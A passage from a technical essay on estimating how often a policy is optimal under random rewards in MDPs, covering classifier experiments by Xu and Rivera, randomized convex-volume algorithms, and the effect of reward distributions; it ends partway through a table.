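For the robot, the correct probability of heads is 0.57 for either settling policy, 0.55 for always switching and 0.09 for always staying. The best possible classifier predicts "tails" for always staying and "heads" for the rest, and is right only 61% of the time. Even the best possible classifier can therefore have poor accuracy, because the two ways of producing policies overlap. Accuracy does give a lower bound on how much the two distributions over policies differ. If a classifier is right with probability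 a on new examples, their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of policies, is at least 2a − 1.

### The experiment with 10,000 MDPs

For their case study, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs in which every state had a self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. They solved half of the MDPs for an optimal policy and assigned random policies to the other half, so each MDP supplied one training example. In the main version, the rewards were sparse because they gave random rewards only to some randomly chosen transitions.

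The classifiers were a logistic regression and a small neural network with three layers. They received some of the following information, but never the rewards:

- the policy itself, with the transition table and the discount factor
- how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each state, and how long the loop is
- how many states are directly reachable from the states the policy visits ("out-arrows")
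- whether the policy takes self-loops

Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Policies with more out-arrows were more likely to come from reward sampling, and those with more self-loops were less likely to. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression. Neither model could reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition. Xu and Rivera also found it harder to train classifiers on MDPs with fully random transitions, which is expected if nearly all scores there are close to 1.

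They interpret the useful features as signs of power-seeking, since an agent that avoids self-loops and passes through well-connected states keeps its options open. The self-loop result also has a simpler explanation, which accounts for the low score of the robot's always-stay policy too. Staying put in several states is optimal only if the rewards for staying in them are nearly equal. A uniformly random policy in these MDPs takes a self-loop in at least 2.5 of the 10 states on average, which is more than is optimal under most reward functions. The classifier has detected a real regularity of optimal policies, but that regularity may or may not amount to goal-directedness.

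### What such a classifier estimates

A classifier whose only inputs are a policy's features gives the same odds to all policies that share those features. At best, these odds equal the average of the policies' scores. Suppose the only feature for the robot is whether it stays in A. Always staying scores 0.094 and settling in A scores 1.345, but the classifier has to give both odds of 0.72. If the feature is instead the number of rooms in which the robot stays, the odds equal each policy's score exactly, because only the two settling policies share a value, and their scores are equal.

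Training on many MDPs adds a second kind of averaging. Suppose half of the training examples come from the robot with γ = 0.5, where always staying scores 0.54, and half from the robot with γ = 0.9, where it scores 0.094. If the classifier isn't given γ, its best estimate for always staying is the average, 0.32, which is wrong for both robots.

In Xu and Rivera's experiment, γ was fixed but the transitions varied, so a logistic regression on the number of self-loops estimates the average score of policies with that many self-loops across all the MDPs their generator produces. It also assumes that each extra self-loop multiplies the score by the same factor. The regression can show which kinds of policy tend to be optimal for many rewards, but it predicts poorly for a particular policy in a particular MDP unless its features capture everything relevant. The classifiers given the whole policy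 and the transition table had that information in principle, but Xu and Rivera say that it needs more processing before a classifier can use it. They suggest graph neural networks, which operate directly on the connections between states.

Sparse rewards can also produce ties between optimal policies. If the only nonzero rewards are negative, every policy that avoids those transitions is optimal, and the solver needs a rule to choose one. A classifier may then learn this tie-breaking rule along with the structure of the cones.

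For an environment of this size, we could have checked all of this directly. Running 100 million membership tests for each of a few hundred policies would take some hours of computing and give reliable scores to compare with the classifier's odds. The reward functions would have to be drawn from the same sparse distribution, with ties treated the same way. Xu and Rivera instead judge their classifiers by their loss and by how well they generalise.

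### The taxi tests

The main issue in Xu and Rivera's next experiment was generalisation. The experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so there are about 10³⁸⁹ policies.

They trained policies with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error. They trained 50 policies on rewards for every state and 50 on sparse rewards close to zero in 99% of states. An ensemble of 40 graph neural networks then learned to tell the two groups apart, and with enough training the test loss fell below 0.2 (guessing at random gives about 0.69). They also trained classifiers to separate reward-trained policies from random ones.

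The classifiers could thus recognise their own kind of training data. The harder test was to apply them to policies of other kinds, where Xu and Rivera had expectations about the outcome:

| Policies | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Taxi's normal reward | Goal-directed, perhaps resembling sparse-reward policies | Clearly reward-trained, but not sparse |
| Chosen by a search algorithm that looks ahead | More goal-directed than the above | About the same, with less confidence |
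| Half of the actions that stay in place replaced by moves | Less typical of reward-trained policies | Rated even more strongly as reward-trained |
| 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | Less goal-directed | Rating roughly unchanged |

In the most damaging test, Xu and Rivera swapped the actions in pairs throughout the policy, so that a taxi that would have driven north drove south, and one that would have driven east drove west. They also swapped the two remaining actions, pick-up and drop-off, but these usually change nothing, so a taxi that had stood still before the swap still did. The rating didn't change, although a measure of goal pursuit should give a very different rating to a policy that does the opposite of what it learned in nearly every state. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is, and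 describe the generalisation tests as inconclusive.

I think the tests count against the Taxi classifiers more clearly than "inconclusive" suggests, but not against the score itself, which the classifiers could not have estimated. The classifiers' examples came from a training procedure, so the odds compare how likely two training procedures are to produce a policy, and any quirk of Q-learning can affect those odds. The sparse-against-dense version doesn't involve uniformly random policies. The classifiers also had only 100 trained policies to learn from, and Xu and Rivera chose the members of the ensemble by their test loss, which makes that loss look better than it would on new data.

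### Language models

Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. A language model has too many states to list, so they replaced sparse and dense rewards with sparse and dense loss functions. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on every token (word fragment) of a set of maths problems and others on only one or ten random tokens per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

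When Xu and Rivera applied the classifier to models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, it correctly ranked one-token models as the most sparse, followed by ten-token models and then dense ones. They report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. The classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call tentative.

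This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect on the activations, and that the effect carries over between two similar datasets. It doesn't estimate an optimality probability, because there is no reward distribution to sample from and no set of policies to compare with. Xu and Rivera also acknowledge that the classifier may have learned features of their fine-tuning process.

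### Very high and very low scores

Even in a small MDP with perfect labels, a classifier has trouble estimating extreme scores. Because scores average 1, we should expect no more than five of 5,000 random training policies to score 1,000 or more. Similarly, policies with scores below 0.001 make up less than a thousandth of the examples from reward sampling. A classifier can still output odds of 10,000 to 1, but those odds come from the shape of the fitted curve, with hardly any data to correct them.

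Xu and Rivera anticipate part of this problem. If policies from the two sources are too easy to tell apart, the classifier's outputs crowd near 0 and 1 and the odds become numerically unstable. Their remedy is to put intermediate ways of sampling policies between the two extremes and multiply the ratios. For sparse rewards, for example,

$$\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse})}{P(\pi\mid\text{uniform})}=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse})}{P(\pi\mid\text{dense})}\cdot\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{dense})}{P(\pi\mid\text{uniform})}.$$

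As another intermediate step, they propose drawing a random value for every state, drawing a reward consistent with those values, and taking the optimal policy for that reward.

If each ratio in such a chain is moderate, each classifier has plenty of examples from both sides. The errors accumulate, so ten independent ratios with a relative error of 5% each give a product with an error of about 16%. That error is acceptable when the alternative is to wait for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹². Multi-stage sampling algorithms for volumes accept a similar accumulation of error when they use a chain of nested regions.

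## Randomized algorithms for very small volumes

Direct sampling is impractical when a policy is optimal for only a tiny fraction of rewards, because almost every sampled reward falls outside that region. Randomized volume algorithms instead use a chain of nested sets that shrinks from the whole reward space to this region. Each set fills a sizeable fraction of the one around it, and the product of these fractions is the probability that the policy is optimal for a randomly drawn reward.

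In 1991, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan used such a chain in the first polynomial-time randomized algorithm for the volume of a convex body. Lovász and Simonovits describe its two phases. The first changes coordinates so that the body K, in n dimensions, contains the unit ball B and lies inside a ball of radius $n^{3/2}$ with the same centre. The second intersects K with balls of growing radius, $K_i = K\cap 2^{i/n}B$. The smallest set is the unit ball itself, whose volume has a simple formula, and the largest is K, so

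$$\mathrm{vol}(K)=\mathrm{vol}(B)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K_1)}{\mathrm{vol}(K_0)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K_2)}{\mathrm{vol}(K_1)}\cdots\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K_m)}{\mathrm{vol}(K_{m-1})}.$$

None of these ratios exceeds 2. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (Ge, Ma and Zhang, 2014) gives a short proof. Because K is convex and contains the origin, stretching $K_i$ by a factor of $2^{1/n}$ covers $K_{i+1}$, and in n dimensions this stretch doubles the volume. To estimate a ratio, the algorithm draws random points from the larger set and counts how many fall in the smaller one. On average at least half do, so hits are not rare. In 40 dimensions the chain has about 320 balls.

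Drawing random points from a set like $K_{i+1}$ is difficult because the set has no simple formula. The algorithm uses a random walk that stays inside the set and runs until its position is almost uniformly distributed.

### Lowering a threshold on the advantages

For a reward cone, we can use a chain of sets that follow the cone's shape more closely than balls do. Let $K_\tau$ be the set of rewards under which no action has an advantage above τ. This set contains almost every reward when τ is very large, shrinks as τ falls, and equals the reward cone at τ = 0. For τ > 0, the sets are convex because each inequality still defines a half-space, but they aren't cones because doubling a reward doubles its advantages.

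We can choose the thresholds as we go:

1. Draw rewards from the reward distribution and compute the largest advantage under each of them.
2. Take the median of these numbers as the first threshold. About half of the reward distribution then lies in the first set.
3. Draw new rewards from inside that set with a random walk, and take the median of their largest advantages as the next threshold.
4. Continue until at least half of the rewards in a stage have no positive advantage, and make zero the last threshold.
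5. Keep the thresholds, draw fresh rewards at every stage, and multiply the fractions that fall in the next set.

*Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) uses this procedure to estimate the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies any given set of linear inequalities. The fifth step needs fresh draws because reusing the sample that set the thresholds biases the estimate. The bias was severe with 2, 4 or 8 draws per stage. With 16 draws the thresholds were good enough, so choosing them takes little computation compared with the final estimate.

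An average policy with 10 states and 4 actions has probability $4^{-10}=2^{-20}$, so its chain has about 20 halvings. If a stage uses N independent draws and its true fraction is 1/2, the squared relative error of its estimate is about 1/N. The squared relative errors of independent stages add, so 2,000 draws per stage give a total of 20/2,000 = 0.01, or a relative error of 10%. This takes 40,000 draws in total, compared with 105 million for direct sampling.

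With T halvings and a target error of ε, the total is T²/ε². For twenty states this is 160,000 draws, and for a hundred states it is 4 million. The cost now grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/p, whereas for direct sampling it grows with 1/p itself. (Halving isn't quite optimal. Stages that keep a fifth of the set would need about a quarter fewer independent draws in total, and Gessner and colleagues note that engineers who estimate failure probabilities often keep only a tenth.)

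For the two-room robot that always stays, with Gaussian rewards and γ = 0.9, thresholds of about 9.1, 4.3, 2.1, 0.97 and 0.24 give sets with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The cone of rewards for which this policy is optimal has probability 0.024 and fills about 76% of the last set. With state rewards, the same policy is optimal only for rewards on a line. The thresholds then roughly halve at every stage and never reach zero, which is a sign that the cone may have no volume. A linear program can check this by searching for a reward that makes the policy strictly optimal.

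### Rewards that make the policy nearly optimal

The intermediate sets are also of interest in themselves, because they contain only rewards under which the policy loses a limited amount. The value of any rival policy exceeds the value of π by the discounted sum of the advantages that the rival collects. If none of these advantages is above τ, then

$$V^{\pi'}(s)-V^\pi(s)\;\le\;\tau+\gamma\tau+\gamma^2\tau+\dots\;=\;\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

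Conversely, if some action has an advantage above τ, taking it once and then following π gains more than τ. The set $K_\tau$ therefore contains every reward for which π is within τ of optimal from all states, and no reward for which π loses more than τ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 these two limits differ by a factor of ten. For the robot that always stays, the smaller one is usually closer to the actual loss. If the robot should be in room B, the best alternative policy switches rooms once and then stays, so it collects a positive advantage only once. The loss is close to τ/(1 − γ) only if the robot would gain by switching at every step.

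How strict a threshold is depends on the size of the rewards. The always-staying robot's values have a standard deviation of 10 under Gaussian rewards, so the first set, whose threshold is 9.1, includes many rewards for which staying is a poor choice. By the last few stages, the policy is close to optimal for the rewards in the set.

This also works for policies that randomise. Their optimality probability is normally zero, but $K_\tau$ has positive probability for every τ above zero. We could stop at a chosen positive threshold and report the share of rewards for which such a policy is nearly optimal, without first replacing it with a deterministic one.

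### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run is one of the standard random walks for drawing points from a convex set. For the set $K_\tau$ inside a box of uniform rewards, one step goes as follows:

1. From the current reward r, choose a direction u uniformly at random.
2. Compute the advantages under r and under u. At the point r + tu, action i has advantage $A_i(r)+tA_i(u)$, so the condition that this stays at or below τ limits t on one side.
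3. Combine these limits with the walls of the box to find the segment of the line that lies inside the set.
4. Move to a uniformly random point on the segment.

In Xu and Rivera's environment, a hit-and-run step requires two policy evaluations, 30 limits from the advantages and 80 from the box. The step never lands outside the set, whereas a ball walk proposes a random point in a small ball around the current one and stays put if that point is outside. Zhang (2026) points out in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that hit-and-run also has no step size to tune and can make long moves even from a narrow corner.

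For Gaussian rewards, Gessner and colleagues use a method related to hit-and-run. At each step, they draw a new Gaussian vector ν and move along the ellipse r cos θ + ν sin θ, which passes through the current reward r. The boundary of each inequality crosses the ellipse at no more than two angles, apart from exceptional cases, and a formula gives those angles. They then pick θ uniformly at random from the angles that satisfy every inequality, which gives the next reward. Like hit-and-run, this step never rejects a point, however small the set is.

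Successive points of any such walk are correlated, so a thousand steps provide less information than a thousand independent draws. In their hardest tests, Gessner and colleagues estimated three orthant probabilities in 1,000 dimensions, each close to $2^{-160}$, using 256 draws per stage and repeating each estimate five times. With independent draws, the base-2 logarithm of the estimate would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1. The observed values were between 2.1 and 4.3, so a typical run was off by a factor of 4 to 20. Estimating a number near 10⁻⁴⁸ to within one or two orders of magnitude in this way took about 20 minutes on six processors. Reducing the error to 10% would take roughly three to twelve days on the same machine.

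### Thin cones and rounding

The number of steps a walk needs depends on the shape of the set. When γ is close to 1, the cone of the robot that always stays is thin in one direction, because the two stay rewards have to be nearly equal. It is long in another direction, because if switching earns nothing, both stay rewards can rise or fall together anywhere between 0 and 1.

A random direction almost always has some component along the narrow side of the set, so most of the segments in hit-and-run are short. The walk has to make many small moves back and forth to cross the long side, and moves a tenth as long take about a hundred times as many steps. Zhang recounts older theorems about hit-and-run in which the number of steps grows as $n^2(R/r)^2$ for a set that contains a ball of radius r and fits in a ball of radius R.

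The remedy is a linear change of coordinates, called rounding. For the robot, we could describe the two stay rewards by their average and by their difference divided by 1 − γ. The long and narrow sides then have comparable lengths for any γ close to 1. A linear change multiplies every volume by the same known factor, so it doesn't affect the ratios between nested sets.

In 40 dimensions we usually don't know the narrow directions in advance. A rounding algorithm draws some points, estimates how much they vary in each direction, stretches the directions with little variation, and repeats. The aim is isotropic position, where the mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. Zhang proves that hit-and-run needs only about n² steps, up to logarithmic factors, for a convex body in this position, which matches the best bound for the ball walk.

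The theorem assumes a warm start, meaning that the starting distribution's density is never more than a moderate multiple of the target's. Nested sets provide warm starts with little extra computation. About half of the points from one stage already lie in the next set, and they are close to uniformly distributed there, so the next walk can start from one of them.

### Gaussian cooling

Nested sets have hard edges, so a point either counts or doesn't. Cousins and Vempala (2014), in *Gaussian Cooling and O*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*, replace the chain of sets with a chain of Gaussian weights on a single body K. Each weight is

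$$f_\sigma(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\text{ inside }K,\qquad f_\sigma(x)=0\text{ outside}.$$

They assume that K contains the unit ball around the origin and begin with σ² = 1/(4n). Points from this Gaussian are typically at distance 1/2 from the origin, so nearly all of its probability mass is inside K, and the integral of the weight over K is very close to $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}$. The algorithm then increases σ in small steps until the weight is flat enough to switch to the constant weight 1, whose integral over K is the volume.

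At each step, a ball walk draws points $X_1,\dots,X_k$ from the current weight. The average of

$$\frac{f_{\text{next}}(X_j)}{f_{\text{current}}(X_j)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the ratio between the next integral and the current one. Multiplying all these ratios by the first integral gives the volume. Every point contributes a number above zero, and the steps are small enough to keep the variance of these numbers low.

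The improvement came from the schedule for σ². While σ² is below 1, each step multiplies it by 1 + 1/n, so in 40 dimensions it takes about 206 steps to get from 1/160 to 1. Above 1, the factor is about 1 + σ²/n, so doubling σ² takes about n/σ² steps. Drawing a point takes about σ²n² moves of the walk. The product of these two counts is about n³ for any σ² above 1, because the larger steps offset the slower sampling.

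Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling*, explain what limits how fast σ can grow. In high dimensions, points drawn from one of these weighted distributions lie in a thin shell around the origin. A larger σ moves the shell outwards, and two successive shells have to overlap for points from one to be useful for the next. They prove a bound on the shells' thickness that holds throughout the schedule. For a body near isotropic position, this lets an algorithm produce its first random point with about $n^{2.5}$ membership queries and no warm start. Their earlier bound, in *Faster Logconcave Sampling from a Cold Start in High Dimension* (2025), was about $n^{2.75}$.

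Cousins and Vempala have a second theorem, for the probability of a convex set under a standard Gaussian, but it requires the set to contain the unit ball around the Gaussian's centre. *A Cubic Algorithm for Computing Gaussian Volume* (2013) relaxes this condition so that the centre may lie anywhere in a unit ball inside the set. A reward cone with two or more independent inequalities meets neither condition, because its tip is at the centre and no ball inside the cone can touch the tip. However, under Gaussian rewards the optimality probability depends only on the cone's solid angle and equals the share of the unit ball that lies in the cone, so we can apply an ordinary volume algorithm to the part of the cone inside the ball.

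### From n²³ to n³

Theorists measure these algorithms by the number of membership queries they make, where each query asks whether a point lies in the body. For a reward cone, a query tests whether a reward function lies in the cone. The bounds below are for a fixed relative error and omit logarithmic factors. Lovász and Simonovits list the early bounds, and Zhang reviews the later history.

| Year | Queries for the volume | Main change |
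|---|---|---|
| 1991 | n²³ | Nested bodies and a walk on a grid |
| 1993 | n⁷ | Smoother functions, and rounding that needs to hold only approximately |
| 1997 | n⁵ | A sharper analysis of the ball walk |
| 2003 | n⁴ | Exponential weights in place of nested bodies |
| 2014 | n³, for well-rounded bodies | Gaussian cooling |
| 2026 | n³, for any body between two known balls | Faster rounding |

A well-rounded body contains the unit ball, and its points have an average squared distance from the origin of order n. Gaussian cooling achieved about n³ queries only for such bodies, and rounding an arbitrary body first took more, most recently about $n^{3.5}$. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, October 2026) gives an algorithm that rounds any convex body with about n³ queries, given the radii r and R of two balls with the same known centre, one inside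 the body and one containing it. Combined with Gaussian cooling, this estimates the volume to relative error ε with about n³/ε² queries.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm also starts from a narrow Gaussian and widens it, but it doubles σ² in every phase. This can leave the next distribution badly stretched, which would make a ball walk slow, so they instead simulate a particle that travels in straight lines and bounces off the boundary. If the variance in the longest direction is κ, this takes about n²√κ queries per point, compared with n²κ for the ball walk.

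Reward cones meet the condition on r and R. If every action that the policy takes has a reward of 1/2 and every other action has a reward of −1/2, each untaken action has an advantage of −1. Moving the reward vector by a distance δ changes any advantage by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so a ball of radius (1 − γ)/2 around this reward lies inside the cone. The ball also lies inside Xu and Rivera's box. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the ball's radius is 0.05, and a ball of radius about 9.5 around the same point contains the box. Because R/r enters the new bound only through logarithms, even γ = 0.999 raises the bound very little. Approximating an optimality probability under uniform state-action rewards therefore takes polynomial time, although computing it exactly is #P-hard for some MDPs.

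It is unknown whether estimating volume requires about n³ membership queries. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem by Rademacher and Vempala that any randomized algorithm restricted to membership queries needs at least about n² of them, even for higher-dimensional versions of parallelograms. Liu and colleagues prove that rounding needs at least about n³ queries, so an algorithm that estimates volume with fewer would have to avoid full rounding.

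### Using the inequalities themselves

These lower bounds apply to algorithms that can only test whether a point is in the set. For an MDP we also know the inequalities that define the set, and some random walks use them to adapt each step to its shape. Near a boundary, these walks take short steps towards it and longer steps alongside it, so a thin set needs no separate rounding.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry*, proved the fastest bound of this kind in October. For a polytope with m inequalities, their algorithm returns an almost uniformly distributed point after about m iterations, up to logarithmic factors, and needs no warm start. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a few operations on large matrices. The ratio R/r affects only the search for a central starting point, and only through its logarithm.

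A policy's cone inside Xu and Rivera's box has 110 inequalities in 40 dimensions. Gu and colleagues list n⁴ iterations for hit-and-run without a warm start, including rounding. That would be 2.56 million iterations here, compared with 110 for their own method. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and a hit-and-run iteration takes much less computation than one of theirs, so the real gain could be far smaller. The result also covers only sampling, so we would still need a chain of nested sets or weights to turn the random points into a volume.

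### What programs can do

Nobody runs these algorithms with the settings in the proofs. Cousins and Vempala's algorithm takes at least $10^{16}n^2\log(1/\nu)$ steps of the ball walk to draw one point, where ν = (ε/n)¹⁶. In 40 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this is about 1.5 × 10²¹ steps, which would take almost 50 million years at a million steps per second.

Practical programs keep the structure of the algorithm but use much shorter walks. They lose the guarantee, so the evidence for their accuracy comes from tests. Ge and colleagues' program PolyVest estimated the volume of a 40-dimensional cube in 73 seconds on a desktop computer, and the result was 7% below the true value. They also tested it on a random polytope with 40 dimensions and 100 inequalities, which is close in size to Xu and Rivera's problem. Over 100 runs, the volume estimates had a standard deviation of about 6%.

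PolyVest saves time by running hit-and-run only along the coordinate axes, which for rewards means changing one reward value at a time. Ten million such steps took 27 seconds in 40 dimensions, compared with 61 seconds for steps in random directions. PolyVest also works from the largest set inwards and reuses sampled points that already lie in the smaller sets, which cut the running time by more than 70% on many polytopes.

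*Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies* (Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2019) shortens the chain. Its algorithm uses statistical tests to choose each ball so that the ratio of volumes between neighbouring sets stays within a chosen range, such as 0.25 to 0.3. For polytopes described by inequalities, the program was faster than Cousins and Vempala's in up to 100 dimensions. For one 100-dimensional polytope described by its corners, it needed two balls and took 406 seconds.

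The R package Volesti, introduced in *Volesti* (2020), implements the same method. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) compares the package's estimates with exact volumes in small cases and reports that they are very close. The hardest of these polytopes has 21 dimensions, and 20 runs on it took about five minutes in total.

None of these test sets consists of reward cones, and the thin cones of policies like always staying are likely to be harder. Numerical precision is one concern. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (2025) reports polytopes that both PolyVest and an exact program wrongly classified as having zero volume. Such an error would give a rarely optimal policy an optimality probability of zero.

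A simple safeguard is to run the walk again with ten times as many steps and see whether the estimate changes. Ge and colleagues also cut a polytope in two with a random plane and check that the estimated volumes of the parts add up to that of the whole. In a small MDP, we can similarly check that the optimality probabilities of all the policies sum to 1. For policies that aren't too rare, 100 million direct draws also give an estimate that doesn't rely on a walk.

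### Unions of cones

So far we have estimated the volume of one policy's cone. The rewards that make a single action optimal form a union of such cones, which is usually not convex. Suppose the robot gets 0.8 for staying in A. If staying in B gives 1 and switching gives 0, it should leave A. If switching gives 1 in both rooms and staying in B gives 0, it should also leave A. But if we average these two reward functions, staying in B and switching each give 0.5, so the robot should stay in A. The guarantees for hit-and-run and Gaussian cooling rely on convexity, so they don't apply to a non-convex union.

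With state-action rewards, the cones of different policies overlap only along their boundaries, so we can add their probabilities. This doesn't work for near-optimal sets, which overlap more. If we want to know how often at least one of 50 candidate policies is nearly optimal, adding the 50 probabilities would count many rewards several times.

The classical correction for this goes back to Karp and Luby. In one version, we pick a body with probability proportional to its volume, draw a random point in it, and count how many of the bodies contain that point. We then record one divided by that count, so a point that lies in five bodies counts as one fifth. The average of these fractions, multiplied by the sum of the volumes, estimates the volume of the union.

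*Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (Banerjee, Bal and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods of this kind can fail when a random walk supplies the points. For example, 199 bodies could share a large core, each with a small petal of its own that has 1/199 of the core's volume. A sampler that never visits the petals misses only half a percent of each body, so it passes the usual test of being close to uniform. But together the petals are as large as the core, so an estimate based on this sampler would include only half of the union's volume.

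Their algorithm therefore requires a sampler whose density is nearly correct almost everywhere in the body, and they prove that hit-and-run achieves this after a polynomial number of steps. The algorithm estimates the volume of each body and keeps a random set of representative points, with the number from each body proportional to its estimated volume. For M bodies and relative error ε, it needs about M/ε² random points and a number of volume estimates proportional to M.

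This is realistic for a list of 50 policies. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* describes a practical program that handles unions of 40 polytopes in 35 dimensions, although Banerjee and colleagues point out that its random walks are much shorter than the theory requires.

The method is impractical for estimating the probability that a single action is optimal, because it needs a separate volume estimate for each policy that takes the action. In Xu and Rivera's environment, 4⁹ = 262,144 policies take a given action in a given state. At 73 seconds per volume, estimating the volumes of all their cones would take 221 days, and each additional state multiplies the number of policies by four. If the action is optimal for a quarter of all rewards, solving 300 randomly drawn MDPs gives the same 10% error.

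## How the choice of reward distribution changes the answer

We can't estimate an optimality probability until we have chosen a reward distribution. Even for the robot with two rooms, a different choice can change the probability slightly, double it or reduce it to zero.

Only the direction of the reward vector affects which policies are optimal, so two reward distributions with the same distribution over directions give the same probability that any given policy is optimal. A standard Gaussian, a uniform distribution on a sphere and a uniform distribution in a ball all give the same probabilities. So does a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by an independent positive random number, even if that number has a heavy-tailed distribution.

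Among distributions with independent rewards, only the Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances makes all directions equally likely. Rewards drawn uniformly from a box are more likely to point towards its corners. Exponential rewards are never negative, so most directions never occur. Rewards that are zero almost everywhere lie on or near the axes.

### One policy under eight distributions

Take the policy of always switching, with γ close to 1. As before, a and b are the rewards for staying in A and B, and c and d are the rewards for switching out of them. In the limit, always switching is optimal when neither a nor b exceeds m = (c + d)/2, the average reward for going back and forth. If the four rewards are independent with the same distribution function F, then a and b each stay below m with probability F(m), so

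$$p=\mathbb{E}\big[F(m)^2\big].$$

For uniform rewards, we can use the range 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, because shifting and rescaling all rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. Then F(m) = m, and the average of m² is the variance of m plus the square of its mean, 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24, or 29.2%. For Gaussian rewards, the arcsine formula gave 30.4% in the same limit.

For exponential rewards, F(m) = 1 − e^(−m). The averages of e^(−m) and e^(−2m) are (2/3)² = 4/9 and (1/2)² = 1/4, so p = 1 − 8/9 + 1/4 = 13/36, or 36.1%.

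Now suppose that one state-action pair, chosen at random, has reward 1 and the other three have reward 0. If the rewarded pair is a switch, the robot should go back and forth to collect the reward as often as possible. If it is a stay, the robot should go to that state and stay. Two of the four pairs are switches, so always switching is optimal with probability 1/2.

With state rewards, always switching is optimal only if the two rooms have equal rewards, which has probability 0 under a continuous distribution.

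| Rewards | Always switch | Settle in A | Settle in B | Always stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 29.2% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 30.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Cauchy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Exponential | 36.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Exponential penalties | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| One random pair rewarded | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| States only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
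| Actions only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the reward depends on whether the robot stays or switches but not on the room, so the robot should always take the action with the higher reward. The results in the last two rows hold for every continuous distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards. Policies that are never optimal in one of these rows are optimal for half of the reward draws in the other.

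If state-action rewards are independent and identically distributed, we can find the full range of the probability that always switching is optimal by sorting the four rewards. The two switch rewards are equally likely to occupy any of the six possible pairs of ranks. Always switching is optimal if they are the top two. It is not optimal for the three pairs that exclude the highest reward, because an average of lower rewards can't beat the highest. In the remaining two pairs, switching has the highest reward and either the lowest or second lowest, so the answer depends on how the rewards are spaced. The probability therefore lies between 1/6 and 1/2 for every continuous distribution, and its exact value depends on the distribution.

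### Skew and tails

Under exponential rewards, most rewards are small and a few are large. A single draw falls below the average of two others with probability 5/9, which helps the policy that collects an average. If we flip the signs, every reward becomes a penalty, the probability falls to 4/9, and the share of reward sets under which always switching is optimal drops from 36.1% to 25%.

Heavy tails affect the answer even without skew. The average of two Gaussian rewards varies less than a single reward, so the long-run plan that earns this average is the best of the three less than a third of the time. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the average of two draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the three plans are equally likely to be best.

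These changes are moderate because the cone for always switching is wide. The relative differences are larger for always staying, whose cone closes as γ approaches 1. Near that limit, the probability that always staying is optimal is about 0.29(1 − γ) for uniform rewards, 0.23(1 − γ) for Gaussian rewards and 0.125(1 − γ) for exponential rewards.

Such factors multiply in larger environments. In an environment made of ten separate copies of the two rooms, always switching in every copy is about 8.5 times as likely to be optimal under exponential rewards as under uniform ones, while always staying is about 4,800 times less likely. An estimate's relative error of 10% therefore applies only to the distribution used to produce it.

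### Correlation and where rewards attach

State rewards and action rewards are the extreme cases of correlated state-action rewards. With Gaussian rewards, we can approach either case gradually by increasing a correlation ρ. In the second column below, ρ is the correlation between the two rewards in the same room. In the third, it is the correlation between the two rewards for the same action. All other pairs are independent, and γ is again close to 1.

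| ρ | Always switch, rewards correlated within rooms | Always switch, rewards correlated within actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| 0.9 | 13.4% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Both columns follow from the arcsine formula. The two advantages have correlation (1 − 2ρ)/(3 − 2ρ) in the first case and (1 + 3ρ)/(3 + ρ) in the second.

Rewards can also be assigned to transitions, so that they depend on which state the agent reaches. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, its expected reward is the average of two independent draws, which varies less than the reward of an action with a certain outcome. For example, an agent that maximizes only its next reward might have three actions, one of which is such a coin toss. With Gaussian transition rewards, the coin toss is best with probability 30.4%, and each of the other two actions is best with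 probability 34.8%. With independent state-action rewards, each of the three is best with probability 1/3.

### Sparse and simple rewards

Most goals that people give to machines concern only a few events. Xu and Rivera therefore also draw sparse rewards. In their case study they pick a number k at random between 1 and the number of transitions, then give random rewards to k transitions. The robot has four transitions. If the chosen rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 and the others are exactly zero, always switching is optimal with the following probabilities near γ = 1, counting ties:

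| Number of rewarded transitions | Always switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
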